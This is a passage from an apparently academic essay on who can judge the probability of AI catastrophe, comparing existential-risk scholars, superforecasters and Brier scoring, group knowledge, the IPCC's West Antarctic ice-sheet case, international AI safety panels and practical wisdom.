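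Their first complaint is that these values are built into the definitions. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. The choice of definition also affects estimates of AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity is lost without advanced technology will see a permanent ban on AI as a catastrophe in itself, while someone else will see it as a way to avoid one.

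They also object to how the field assesses risk. In their view, its best-known books assess hazards one at a time by whether each could kill everyone. This favours AI, because nobody can yet rule out a story about a machine that no one has built, whereas a great deal of evidence limits what people can plausibly say about climate change. Cremer and Kemp say that a field which searches for the one fatal hazard "will end up writing science fiction".

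They also challenge the assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology. They point to weather modification, which the United States used as a weapon in Vietnam. A 1976 convention banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed further research. One example doesn't show that states could stop AI, which is worth far more to them than weather modification. But anyone who thinks the assumption is false should lower their estimate of how likely companies are to build and deploy dangerous systems.

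Finally, they say that the field is unrepresentative and depends on a few rich donors. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded CSER. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had made $196 million of grants on potential risks from AI, though not all of this was for existential risk. Donors who already worry about AI can shape a field by hiring people who share their worry, without asking anyone to change a result. It is hard to say how much this has happened, because Jehn and colleagues did not count publications by funder. Open Philanthropy also funded their review, yet they criticise the field's narrow membership and call for more research on subjects other than AI.

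### Replies to the criticism

Cremer and Kemp expect some readers to reply that existential risk scholars only explore ideas and leave decisions to others. They answer that these scholars seek influence and have it, since the UN Secretary-General and a British prime minister have both taken up the field's work.

A stronger reply is that existential catastrophe can be defined without favouring anyone's values. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at FHI, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that people first make themselves safe and only then decide, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. They concede that nearly everyone would count extinction as a loss, and they want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics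 of different futures. An estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI would then depend much less on the estimator's values than Carlsmith's estimate does, but it would leave out most of what his last two premises cover.

Defenders can also say that the criticism describes the field as it used to be. Beard and Torres say the field's third wave studies connected systems, as Cremer and Kemp recommend, and the *Anthology* reprints their paper as its second chapter. Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp, repeat the complaint about membership but treat it as a problem for the field to solve. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to another.

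The criticism does not show whether current estimates of AI catastrophe are too high or too low. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. But if most members joined the field with similar values and worries, their agreement is weak evidence that its estimates are right.

### Expertise on the answer or on the arguments

Founding a field around a question does not guarantee an answer. Beard and Torres report that another of Wells's books became the founding text of futures studies. More than a century later, nobody has the picture of the future he hoped for.

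Yet a field can begin with almost no evidence and find it later. According to Beard and Torres, scientists largely rejected the idea that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier, a French zoologist, showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. People could then study extinction. Such direct evidence of human extinction would come too late, so existential risk studies has to learn from smaller disasters and near misses.

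How much existential risk scholars know also varies with the hazard. Astronomers already study asteroids and Earth scientists study volcanoes, so existential risk scholars can borrow their results. There were no such established experts on superintelligent AI, and the field's own writers developed many of the best-known arguments about it, including those in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They know these arguments better than almost anyone else, but partly because there was so little evidence for an older discipline to collect.

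Knowing the arguments helps an integrator. A scholar of existential risk should be able to notice when two estimates define catastrophe differently or when a list of premises omits a route to disaster, and she can tell a machine-learning researcher which political assumption the researcher's estimate depends on. These corrections can make an estimate clearer and more complete, but they don't provide the evidence about AI systems or governments that it needs. Most existential risk scholars, like other integrators, have to get that evidence from specialists.

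Third-wave researchers could earn more authority than this by testing their claims about how a shock in one system damages others. Such shocks happen often enough to make this possible. After Covid-19, for example, several studies described how the pandemic had disrupted food supply chains. If members of the field predicted which systems would fail in the next crisis, and were right more often than specialists in those systems, that would be evidence of a skill that bears on Carlsmith's fifth premise. The evidence would be incomplete, because the AI systems in that premise plan their moves, unlike a virus.

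## The view that proven general forecasters are the best judges

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political predictions since the 1980s, thinks anyone who claims insight into the future should have their predictions scored. A long record of scored predictions shows that a person can predict, whereas a doctorate or a senior post shows only that she knows a subject or that colleagues respect her. On this view, the best available judges of the probability of AI catastrophe are people with such a record in many fields, because the question draws on many fields.

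### Why forecasters keep score

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, complain that most expert predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. "This might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%. If the event doesn't occur, the expert can say that it almost did, or that it still will. Partly for this reason, poor predictors can keep their reputations. In Tetlock's 2005 study, experts on world politics struggled to beat simple statistical rules.

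Vague words also mislead people who take advice, as Kent's "serious possibility" did. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give another example in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance" of success, when they meant about 30%.

Tetlock and his colleagues want people with rival views to give probabilities for events whose outcomes anyone can check. If one side's forecasts are repeatedly less accurate, that side comes under pressure to admit its mistakes.

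### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, the version used in Tetlock's tournaments is

Brier score = 2 × (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Some researchers leave out the doubling, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

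Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same three events, and only the second one happens.

| Event | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president loses office (no) | 5% | 0.005 | 20% | 0.08 |
| The oil price passes $115 (yes) | 95% | 0.005 | 70% | 0.18 |
| Two rival navies clash (no) | 90% | 1.62 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.54 | | 0.19 |

Ana was closer than Ben on two of the three questions, but her confident mistake on the third made her average score worse than if she had said 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that Ben is the better forecaster, because one surprising outcome can change who scores better.

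A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by saying what she believes. If she thinks an event is 70% likely, her expected score is 0.42 if she says 70%, 0.50 if she hedges and says 50%, and 0.60 if she exaggerates and says 100%.

### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments for five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which won every year. Thousands of its volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 events, from leadership changes in Zimbabwe to the price of oil. They were general forecasters but not a cross-section of the public, since entrants needed a bachelor's degree and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

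Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the project chose its first superforecasters by taking the 60 best performers from the first year, about the top 2%, and putting them in five teams of 12. If these people had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. In the first week of a question, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained volunteers working alone. In the last week it was 0.07 against 0.26.

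These scores reflect more than individual talent, because the superforecasters were now working together. Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the label. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence of individual skill. The researchers studied 515 volunteers who worked alone, and repeatedly split the questions each had answered into two random halves. A person's accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.75 with their accuracy on the other, far more than luck would produce.

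### How superforecasters work

People can learn some of what good forecasters do in about 45 minutes. The project trained volunteers to begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and only then consider what is special about the case. One question in 2011 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. A forecaster following this advice would first ask how often Italian governments fall within a few months, and then adjust for Berlusconi's own troubles.

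The training also recommended decision trees, which break a question into steps. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, discuss the question of whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. A forecaster who read that most members favoured recognition might think it imminent. Someone who knew the institution would also ask whether a vote would happen in time, because permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay one. Accurate forecasters therefore also need some knowledge of the subject, and those with more political knowledge did better.

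Good forecasters also change their minds often and by small amounts. Atanasov and his co-authors found that volunteers working alone made about two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11 points. The two habits seem to indicate different strengths. People who made small changes tended to have better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent changes started no better than others but finished better, because they kept up with the news.

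According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than other volunteers to share relevant news and to question one another.

### Combining many forecasts

The project's best predictions came from combining many people's forecasts. The most successful rule for combining them gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing. Tetlock and his colleagues credit the rule with a 35% improvement on a plain average.

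Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why making a combined forecast more extreme can help. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be too high by only one point but too low by 50. Such errors pull the average towards the middle, though they don't affect the median in the same way.

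The other reason is that careful people hold back when they know they are missing information. Suppose every forecaster in a group says 60%, each for a different reason. Someone who knew all of their reasons would be entitled to much more confidence than 60%. The researchers correct for both effects with the formula

t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the average forecast and a sets the strength of the push. If a is 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%, and an average of 10% becomes 0.4%.

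With the same a, an average of 3% for human extinction from AI would become about 0.02%. That correction would need evidence. If the forecasters have all read the same few reports, each has less information that the others lack, so the average needs less correction. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or none. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for pushing the average away from the base rate rather than away from 50%, and its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. Researchers usually choose a by testing it on past questions, but AI catastrophe has neither past cases nor an agreed base rate.

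### The transfer argument

The argument from the tournaments to AI catastrophe runs as follows:

1. Superforecasters have predicted short-run events in many fields more accurately than other people who answered the same questions.
2. They did so through skill, not luck.
3. The skill consists mostly of general habits, such as starting from base rates and revising often, that work in any field.
4. The same habits work for a question that is decades away and spans many fields at once.
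5. Superforecasters know enough about those fields, or can learn enough from specialists, to apply the habits.
6. What specialists know beyond this doesn't give them a larger advantage.
7. Superforecasters' probabilities of AI catastrophe are therefore likely to be closer to the truth than other people's.

The conclusion is only that superforecasters are better judges than others. They could be the best available and still be far too unreliable to count as experts by Ballantyne's standard.

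The tournaments support the first two steps well and the third to some degree. Their questions covered many topics, but nearly all were about politics and economics, and new information kept arriving in the news. Correctly answering separate questions about oil and elections is also different from judging how several fields affect one another. A few questions were conditional, asking how likely one event was if another occurred, which is closer to what Carlsmith's premises require.

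The fourth step is the least secure. The median question in Atanasov's study stayed open for 81 days. Carlsmith's question, which superforecasters answered in 2023, runs to 2070, more than 200 times as long. Lawfare reports that traditional forecasting techniques become less accurate for questions several years ahead. Forecasters also lack a good reference class for a base rate, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. The benefit of frequent updating builds up while a question is open, so it can't yet have done much for an estimate about 2070. But superforecasters also did better than others in the first week of a question, so they don't depend on updating alone.

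The Brier score is also poor at grading very small probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of two forecasters showed. If extinction occurred, the median AI expert's 3% in the 2022 tournament would score 1.88 and the median superforecaster's 0.38% would score 1.98, almost the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer the logarithmic score for such questions because it separates the two much more clearly (−3.5 against −5.6, where 0 is perfect). But the logarithmic score also needs outcomes, which these questions don't yet have. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the published figures may be too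 high or too low.

Karger and his co-authors share the psychologists' doubts about far transfer. They expect forecasters to help mainly by tracking near-term warning signs, even if their foresight reaches only one to five years. They expect superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists, but suspect that specialists will be better at choosing which warning signs to watch. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later asked experts to choose such signs for AI.

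Karger and his co-authors propose reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can score for decades. Two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, and they learn within days how close they came. This is meant to make working out the true answer each team's best strategy, since the other team is trying to do the same. But two teams with the same blind spot would predict each other very well. Karger and his co-authors therefore treat the score as a weaker substitute for checking forecasts against real outcomes, to be trusted only where the two have been shown to agree.

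### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project, published superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report. Their combined probability that all six of his premises were true was about 1%. Carlsmith had originally estimated 5% and had already raised that to above 10%. He moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimate, but not heavily, and gave three reasons.

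Carlsmith had read the forecasters' written arguments, and they hadn't changed his mind much. A forecaster would answer that a scored record is evidence of how accurate a person's probabilities are, whether or not she argues well. If Carlsmith changes his estimate only when an argument persuades him, he gives her record no weight. He is also judging objections to his own report. But Karger and his co-authors accept that people need explanations as well as numbers. When a forecaster's record comes from a different kind of question, her arguments are one of the few other things anyone can check.

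Carlsmith was also unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' bare numbers, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. This is a doubt about the fourth step of the transfer argument. A forecaster could accept it and reply that Carlsmith has no long-term record either. If neither has one, the forecaster's skill on short-term questions is still some reason to move towards the forecaster's view, though Carlsmith's years of work on the subject are a reason to move towards his.

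The forecaster could also offer to have her answers checked for consistency, which doesn't require waiting. This test can reveal errors, but passing it doesn't prove the answers right. The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is consistent with their 1% if more than half of the danger comes after 2070 or by routes that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

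Finally, Carlsmith said he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less about AI than he does. He compared himself to the specialists in the 2022 tournament, who also held to their views. Someone who has already adjusted for an expected disagreement shouldn't adjust again when it appears. A forecaster would accept this if Carlsmith had written down beforehand what he expected the reviewers to say. Without such a prediction, it is hard to tell how much of the gap he had already allowed for.

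## The view that groups and institutions hold the expertise

The Good Judgment Project got its best forecasts by combining many people's estimates. Some philosophers go further and claim that a group can know something none of its members knows, or at least something none of them could justify alone. If they are right, a team or an institution might be the expert on the probability of AI catastrophe even though no single person is.

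### A measurement with 99 authors

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a short physics paper from 1983. Its 99 authors reported how often high-energy light striking hydrogen produces charmed particles, which decay almost at once. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five regional groups, which searched millions of photographs and found 47 events of the right kind. The West Coast group analysed about a third of the data, which took 40 people about 60 person-years.

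Many of the paper's 99 authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. A physicist working alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete, because Bugg expected another team to improve on it within three years.

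Hardwig describes the general pattern as a chain of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

If D or E knows that p, a person can know something without having the evidence for it. Anyone who thinks that a knower must have the evidence has to say that the five know p only as a group. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, though he thinks it may be easier to accept that a group can know something.

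The chain works only because someone knows each "if" statement. D's statement connects the work of two other people, and p follows only if she is right about it. On AI catastrophe, specialists like A and B are much easier to find than someone like D.

### Whether a group can know what no member knows

Alexander Bird, in *Social Knowing* (2010), imagines a scientist, Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a field that few people follow. Some years later Dr N. has died, and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then another researcher finds it through an index and uses it. Bird thinks the discovery was part of scientific knowledge the whole time, because people who needed it could find it. On this view, the scientific community can know something that no living person knows.

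Jeroen de Ridder makes a more modest claim in *Epistemic Dependence and Collective Scientific Knowledge* (2014). He calls knowledge collective when scientists depend on one another so heavily that only the group as a whole can justify it. The charm measurement fits this description.

Jennifer Lackey objects in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014) that knowledge should be able to guide action, and that a community can't act on something none of its members is aware of. Suppose Dr N. had discovered that two common medicines are dangerous in combination, but doctors who have never heard of his paper keep prescribing them together. If the medical community knew about the danger, it would be knowingly harming its patients, which seems false.

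A defender of Bird could compare the forgotten paper to a memory. A woman who isn't thinking about her passport still knows where it is, because she will remember when she packs. But packing will remind her, whereas nothing prompts the doctors to search the index. A government deciding what to do about AI would be in the doctors' position if the relevant findings were in different journals and nobody had connected them.

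Lackey's objection has less force against de Ridder, because the physicists all know what their result is and can use it. Only the justification is spread among them. A ship's crew can work the same way. Several sailors take bearings on landmarks, another plots them on a chart, and the captain steers by a position that nobody worked out alone.

Other philosophers accept that groups produce knowledge but think only individuals have it. On their account, each of the 99 physicists knows the result because she has good reason to trust the team, and the experts are the members rather than the group. The difference matters little to a government looking for advice, since the person it consults would have no expertise on the result without the team.

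### What a group would need

A group that was expert on a composite question would need at least three things:

- members whose knowledge covers every component;
- a procedure for working out how the answer to one component affects the others;
- someone who can state the group's answer and defend it.

Covering every component of the question is the easiest condition for a group to meet, because an organiser can recruit people from each field. But having the right members is not enough, since American intelligence agencies had centrifuge specialists when they misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002.

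The procedure for linking members' judgments has to do what D does in Hardwig's chain. If an economist's estimate assumes that governments will not intervene, someone has to notice this and ask the political scientists whether they agree. Later work on combining probabilities shows that no formula can do all of this.

The last condition answers Lackey's objection, because other people can act on the result once someone can state it. The spokesperson need not have all the evidence, but she must know which member can answer each objection, and she must report disagreement honestly. Hardwig says a layperson who faces divided experts can only suspend judgment or choose on a basis that isn't rational. A group that hides its divisions behind agreed wording, as Sherman Kent's office did with "serious possibility", takes away the layperson's chance to suspend judgment.

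### West Antarctica in the 2007 climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, is the best-known institution that tries to do all this. Its volunteer authors assess published climate research. Working Group I covers the physical science, and Working Group II covers the effects on people and nature. Each group's authors work in chapter teams, and governments approve the summary for policymakers.

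The West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the oceans by several metres, is one of the hardest parts of a sea-level forecast. The IPCC gave a long-term estimate for it in 2001 and none in 2007. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to investigate why. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reproduces their introduction and conclusions.

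In 2001 the authors judged that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100, and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it could break up in the longer term. While their successors were writing the 2007 report, new observations showed that parts of the ice sheet were already losing ice quickly, through processes that existing models left out. The 2007 authors wrote that there was "no consensus on their magnitude" and declined to give a figure for West Antarctica for this century or later.

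The IPCC's 2007 report included a table of projected sea-level rise for the twenty-first century. The projections assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at recently observed rates, and a note warned that the ranges excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". According to O'Reilly and colleagues, many readers paid more attention to the numbers than to the warning. Similarly, if a group estimates the probability of AI catastrophe by adding up its components but leaves out the one it finds hardest to estimate, readers are likely to mistake the partial sum for the total.

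The IPCC authors agreed that the new data were the main reason for dropping the estimate. O'Reilly and her colleagues think the way the IPCC organised the work made the uncertainty seem greater. The 2007 report had new writing teams and a new structure, and its outcome also depended on how people were selected and how they worked together. In an earlier account of the case, O'Reilly (2009) describes how ice sheet specialists moved from small, informal workshops in the 1980s to large international projects such as the IPCC.

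Other IPCC authors handled disagreement differently. On climate sensitivity, or how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, they published the full, wide range of plausible values with probabilities. The IPCC's Working Group II gave policymakers a range for the ice sheets' combined long-term contribution to sea level rise, with a stated level of confidence, but Working Group I declined to give one in its own volume.

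Lackey's objection applies to the IPCC, which had the ice specialists it needed but no common rule for what to report when they disagreed. Individual authors may have had good reasons for their own estimates, but a coastal planner who read the summary could not use them.

O'Reilly and her colleagues allow that the writers may have been right not to force agreement, but suggest they could have published the range of possible numbers and said plainly how little they agreed. Curry, a climate scientist, thinks the 2001 report was overconfident and the 2007 report failed to explain what had changed. She would include every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, and where possible judge how likely each one is.

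Later research has not shown which number would have been right. Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections*, added two ways for ice to collapse and found that they could considerably raise sea-level projections under high emissions after 2050. But a Dartmouth College study, described in SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024), found that a rapid collapse of Thwaites, a large glacier in West Antarctica, is highly unlikely this century. Since estimates have moved in both directions, a wide range would probably have served planners better in 2007 than a single figure or none.

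### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, provides the secretariat. Its contributors work at universities such as Oxford and Berkeley, policy institutes such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Others come from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety.

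The contributors cover more of Carlsmith's premises than any one of them could alone. They assess the evidence on deliberate misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society. They don't give a probability of AI catastrophe, but they describe how far experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control.

This is because the report's purpose is to summarise research, and there is little research on how all the components combine. Readers can learn what specialists think about each danger and where they disagree, but they still have to decide for themselves how likely one danger is to lead to another.

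### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and they serve until February 2029, according to Minkara on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington. They include many computer scientists, but also a philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, and a journalist, Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

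The panel's mandate is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement without recommending particular policies, and it excludes military uses of AI. But Carlsmith's fifth premise depends partly on what AI systems could do with weapons and how armed forces would respond. The panel could therefore recruit experts on every component of the question and still have no authority to assess one of the most important.

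The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the United Nations panel's first publication. It came out in July, less than five months after the members took office. Its findings cover seven domains, including the economy, security, human rights and governance. The members affirm a "broad consensus", but none has to endorse every point.

The panel warns that the gap between rapidly improving AI and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophe. It says that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, but it gives no probability that people will lose control. It does describe in words how some components connect, such as how AI systems that write code for AI companies could speed up progress, which would make AI systems harder to control.

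The panel is willing to report other people's forecasts. In its economics section, it cites estimates of how much AI will raise productivity, which differ by a factor of ten or more. In a separate list of evidence gaps, it says that nobody yet knows whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy. If the panel can't confidently combine the parts of the economic question, it has even less basis for combining the parts of the question about AI catastrophe.

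The co-chairs have spoken more strongly than the panel. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said that the risks "to our species" are too high. Readers might mistake these statements for the panel's joint judgment. Bengio's statement is consistent with a risk of either 1% or 50%, and Ressa's is partly a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

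The panel plans thematic briefs and a first full report in 2027. Its members describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may have to decide about AI before the evidence is clear. The dilemma also limits the panel, because if it reports only what the evidence establishes, it will say least about dangers for which the evidence would come too late. Working Group I faced a milder version of this dilemma in 2007 and gave no number.

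### The MIT Delphi study

For *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks and give probabilities. They used the Delphi method, a questionnaire technique that RAND developed. The experts included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risks for banks and other large companies.

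They estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be between 2025 and 2030 in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. In the other scenario, they make practical, cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the practical measures it was still above 5% for all 24, and above 10% for five:

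- dangerous capabilities;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- environmental harm;
- inequality and unemployment;
- concentration of power.

These figures are far higher than most estimates of AI catastrophe, mainly because the study uses a much lower threshold. It counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion of damage, or does intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires ten times as much financial damage, which he treats as only one step toward catastrophe. Going by his comparison with Hurricane Katrina, a single storm of that size would exceed the study's threshold.

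The experts gave a probability for each risk but no combined probability, which readers can't calculate from the separate figures. Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 85% if they are independent, but only 10% if the same chain of events would trigger all 18.

The items on the list probably depend on one another in complicated ways. The list includes "competitive dynamics", in which rivals release unsafe systems to stay ahead, alongside several of the harms it could cause. It also includes "governance failure", which would make most of the other items worse. An expert who gives governance failure a high probability of leading to catastrophe may be including cyberattacks that she has already counted separately.

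Averaging also hides differences in what each expert knows. A bank's risk manager may be a specialist on fraud, but she has no special evidence about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. If she gives a figure for both, only her fraud figure is an expert's judgment. The breadth of the study would help more if the study weighted each answer by the expert's knowledge of that risk, though this would require a way to measure that knowledge.

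MIT's researchers can reply that governments don't need a combined figure. They argue that most established rules for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. If so, one such figure is enough to justify action. This is a reasonable defence of the study's purpose if the separate figures are reliable, but it means giving up on judging the whole question.

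### Overlapping membership

Several people belong to more than one of these groups. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report cites it many times. Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN panel, co-wrote the MIT study. Jessica Newman, Kwan Yee Ng and Patricia Paskov contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and also co-wrote the MIT study. Many of the MIT study's authors answered its questions as experts.

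Some overlap is useful, because a person who works in two groups can tell each what the other has found, and may notice a link between components that neither group has considered. But it also means a government can't count the three groups' warnings as independent, since some of the same people and studies contributed to each one.

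## The view that the whole question calls for practical wisdom

The UN panel can describe the evidence on AI but is not allowed to recommend particular policies. Someone still has to decide what to do while the probability of catastrophe is unsettled, and that takes judgments about what is worth protecting as well as what is likely. Philosophers call the ability to make such decisions well "practical wisdom." If the question about AI catastrophe is ultimately about what to do, a wise person may judge the whole question better than any scientist or forecaster.

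Most philosophers who write about practical wisdom have private decisions in mind, such as when to tell a friend a painful truth. Some of the view's difficulties come from extending their ideas to AI catastrophe, which involves choices that governments make for everyone.

### Aristotle's distinction

The idea goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which distinguishes practical wisdom (phronesis) from technical skill (techne), the knowledge of how to produce something. A boat-builder uses technical skill to make a good boat, and might use practical wisdom to decide whether to build it at all, given everything else that matters.

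Aristotle noticed that deliberate mistakes count against a person's practical wisdom but not against their skill. A chess master who loses on purpose is still more skilled than someone who loses while trying to win, whereas someone who is cruel on purpose is less wise than someone who is cruel by accident.

He also separated practical wisdom from theoretical wisdom, which is understanding how the world is. In *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, the philosophers Swartwood and Tiberius imagine a scientist who understands the origin of the universe, the laws of physics and how people tend to behave. She might still be foolish about what matters in a human life. They explain this with David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Drunk driving makes deaths more likely, but to conclude that people shouldn't do it, we also need the premise that they shouldn't expose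 others to that risk.

In the same way, two people could agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to slow it down. Better forecasts would not settle their disagreement, because one might think the possible medical advances are worth the risk, while the other thinks nobody has the right to take such a risk with other people's lives.

### An official with two estimates

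On this view, a decision-maker needs more than a probability. Suppose an official learns that superforecasters put the scenario in Carlsmith's report at about 1% and that Carlsmith puts it above 10%. She has to decide how much weight to give each figure, and she may have to act before anyone resolves the disagreement.

The official also has to decide what she is trying to prevent, because a permanent ban on AI, for example, counts as a catastrophe under some definitions but not others. If she leaves the definition to technical advisers, they will make part of her decision for her.

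Practical wisdom doesn't give a person special knowledge of the probability of AI catastrophe. A wise person may know less than Carlsmith does about whether AI systems will seek power. The view therefore doesn't offer an alternative to the forecasters' estimates. On this view, even someone who had the right estimate would not yet be an expert on the whole question.

### Wisdom as a firefighter's kind of skill

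Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013), argues that wisdom is the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in firefighting. He defines wisdom as understanding how to conduct oneself, all things considered. A wise person can reliably tell which features of a situation call for which response. For example, when Tamika's friend lies to her, she sees that honesty between them is what matters and that she should confront him gently but directly.

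Such decisions are complex, and people often find them hard to carry out. Firefighters face decisions like this too, and psychologists have studied how they make them. According to the recognition-primed decision model, experienced firefighters recognise a pattern they have met before and see a good course of action without comparing alternatives. Researchers have since found the same in chess players, military tacticians and grain inspectors. From this work, and from studies of musicians, writers and athletes, Swartwood derives five abilities:

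- intuition, or seeing what to do quickly and without conscious effort;
- deliberation, or searching for and testing options when intuition gives no answer or a doubtful one;
- metacognition, or knowing when to trust intuition and when to deliberate;
- self-regulation, or managing fear, fatigue and temptation well enough to carry out the decision;
- self-cultivation, or choosing the practice and experience that will improve the other abilities.

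His argument has three premises. First, people who understand how to act in a complex and demanding area very probably have these five abilities, because human minds have no other good way to cope. Second, wisdom is this kind of understanding, applied to life as a whole. Third, expert decision-making skill consists of the same five abilities. He concludes that wisdom is an expert skill and that people can develop it through practice.

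The first premise is a generalisation from the areas that psychologists have studied. In most of those areas, people find out fairly soon whether they were right, but this may not be true of decisions about life as a whole.

### Choosing the goals

The philosopher Matt Stichter agrees that virtues such as kindness are skills, but he thinks wisdom also requires judging what is worth doing, which other skills don't. In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (2015), he points out that the goal of a skill is essentially fixed. A chess player tries to win, and can become an expert without asking whether chess is worth playing. A tennis player who misses a match to help the victims of a car accident has judged wisely what tennis is worth, but this doesn't make her a better player. Someone can even become an expert torturer without seeing, as a wise person would, that he ought to stop.

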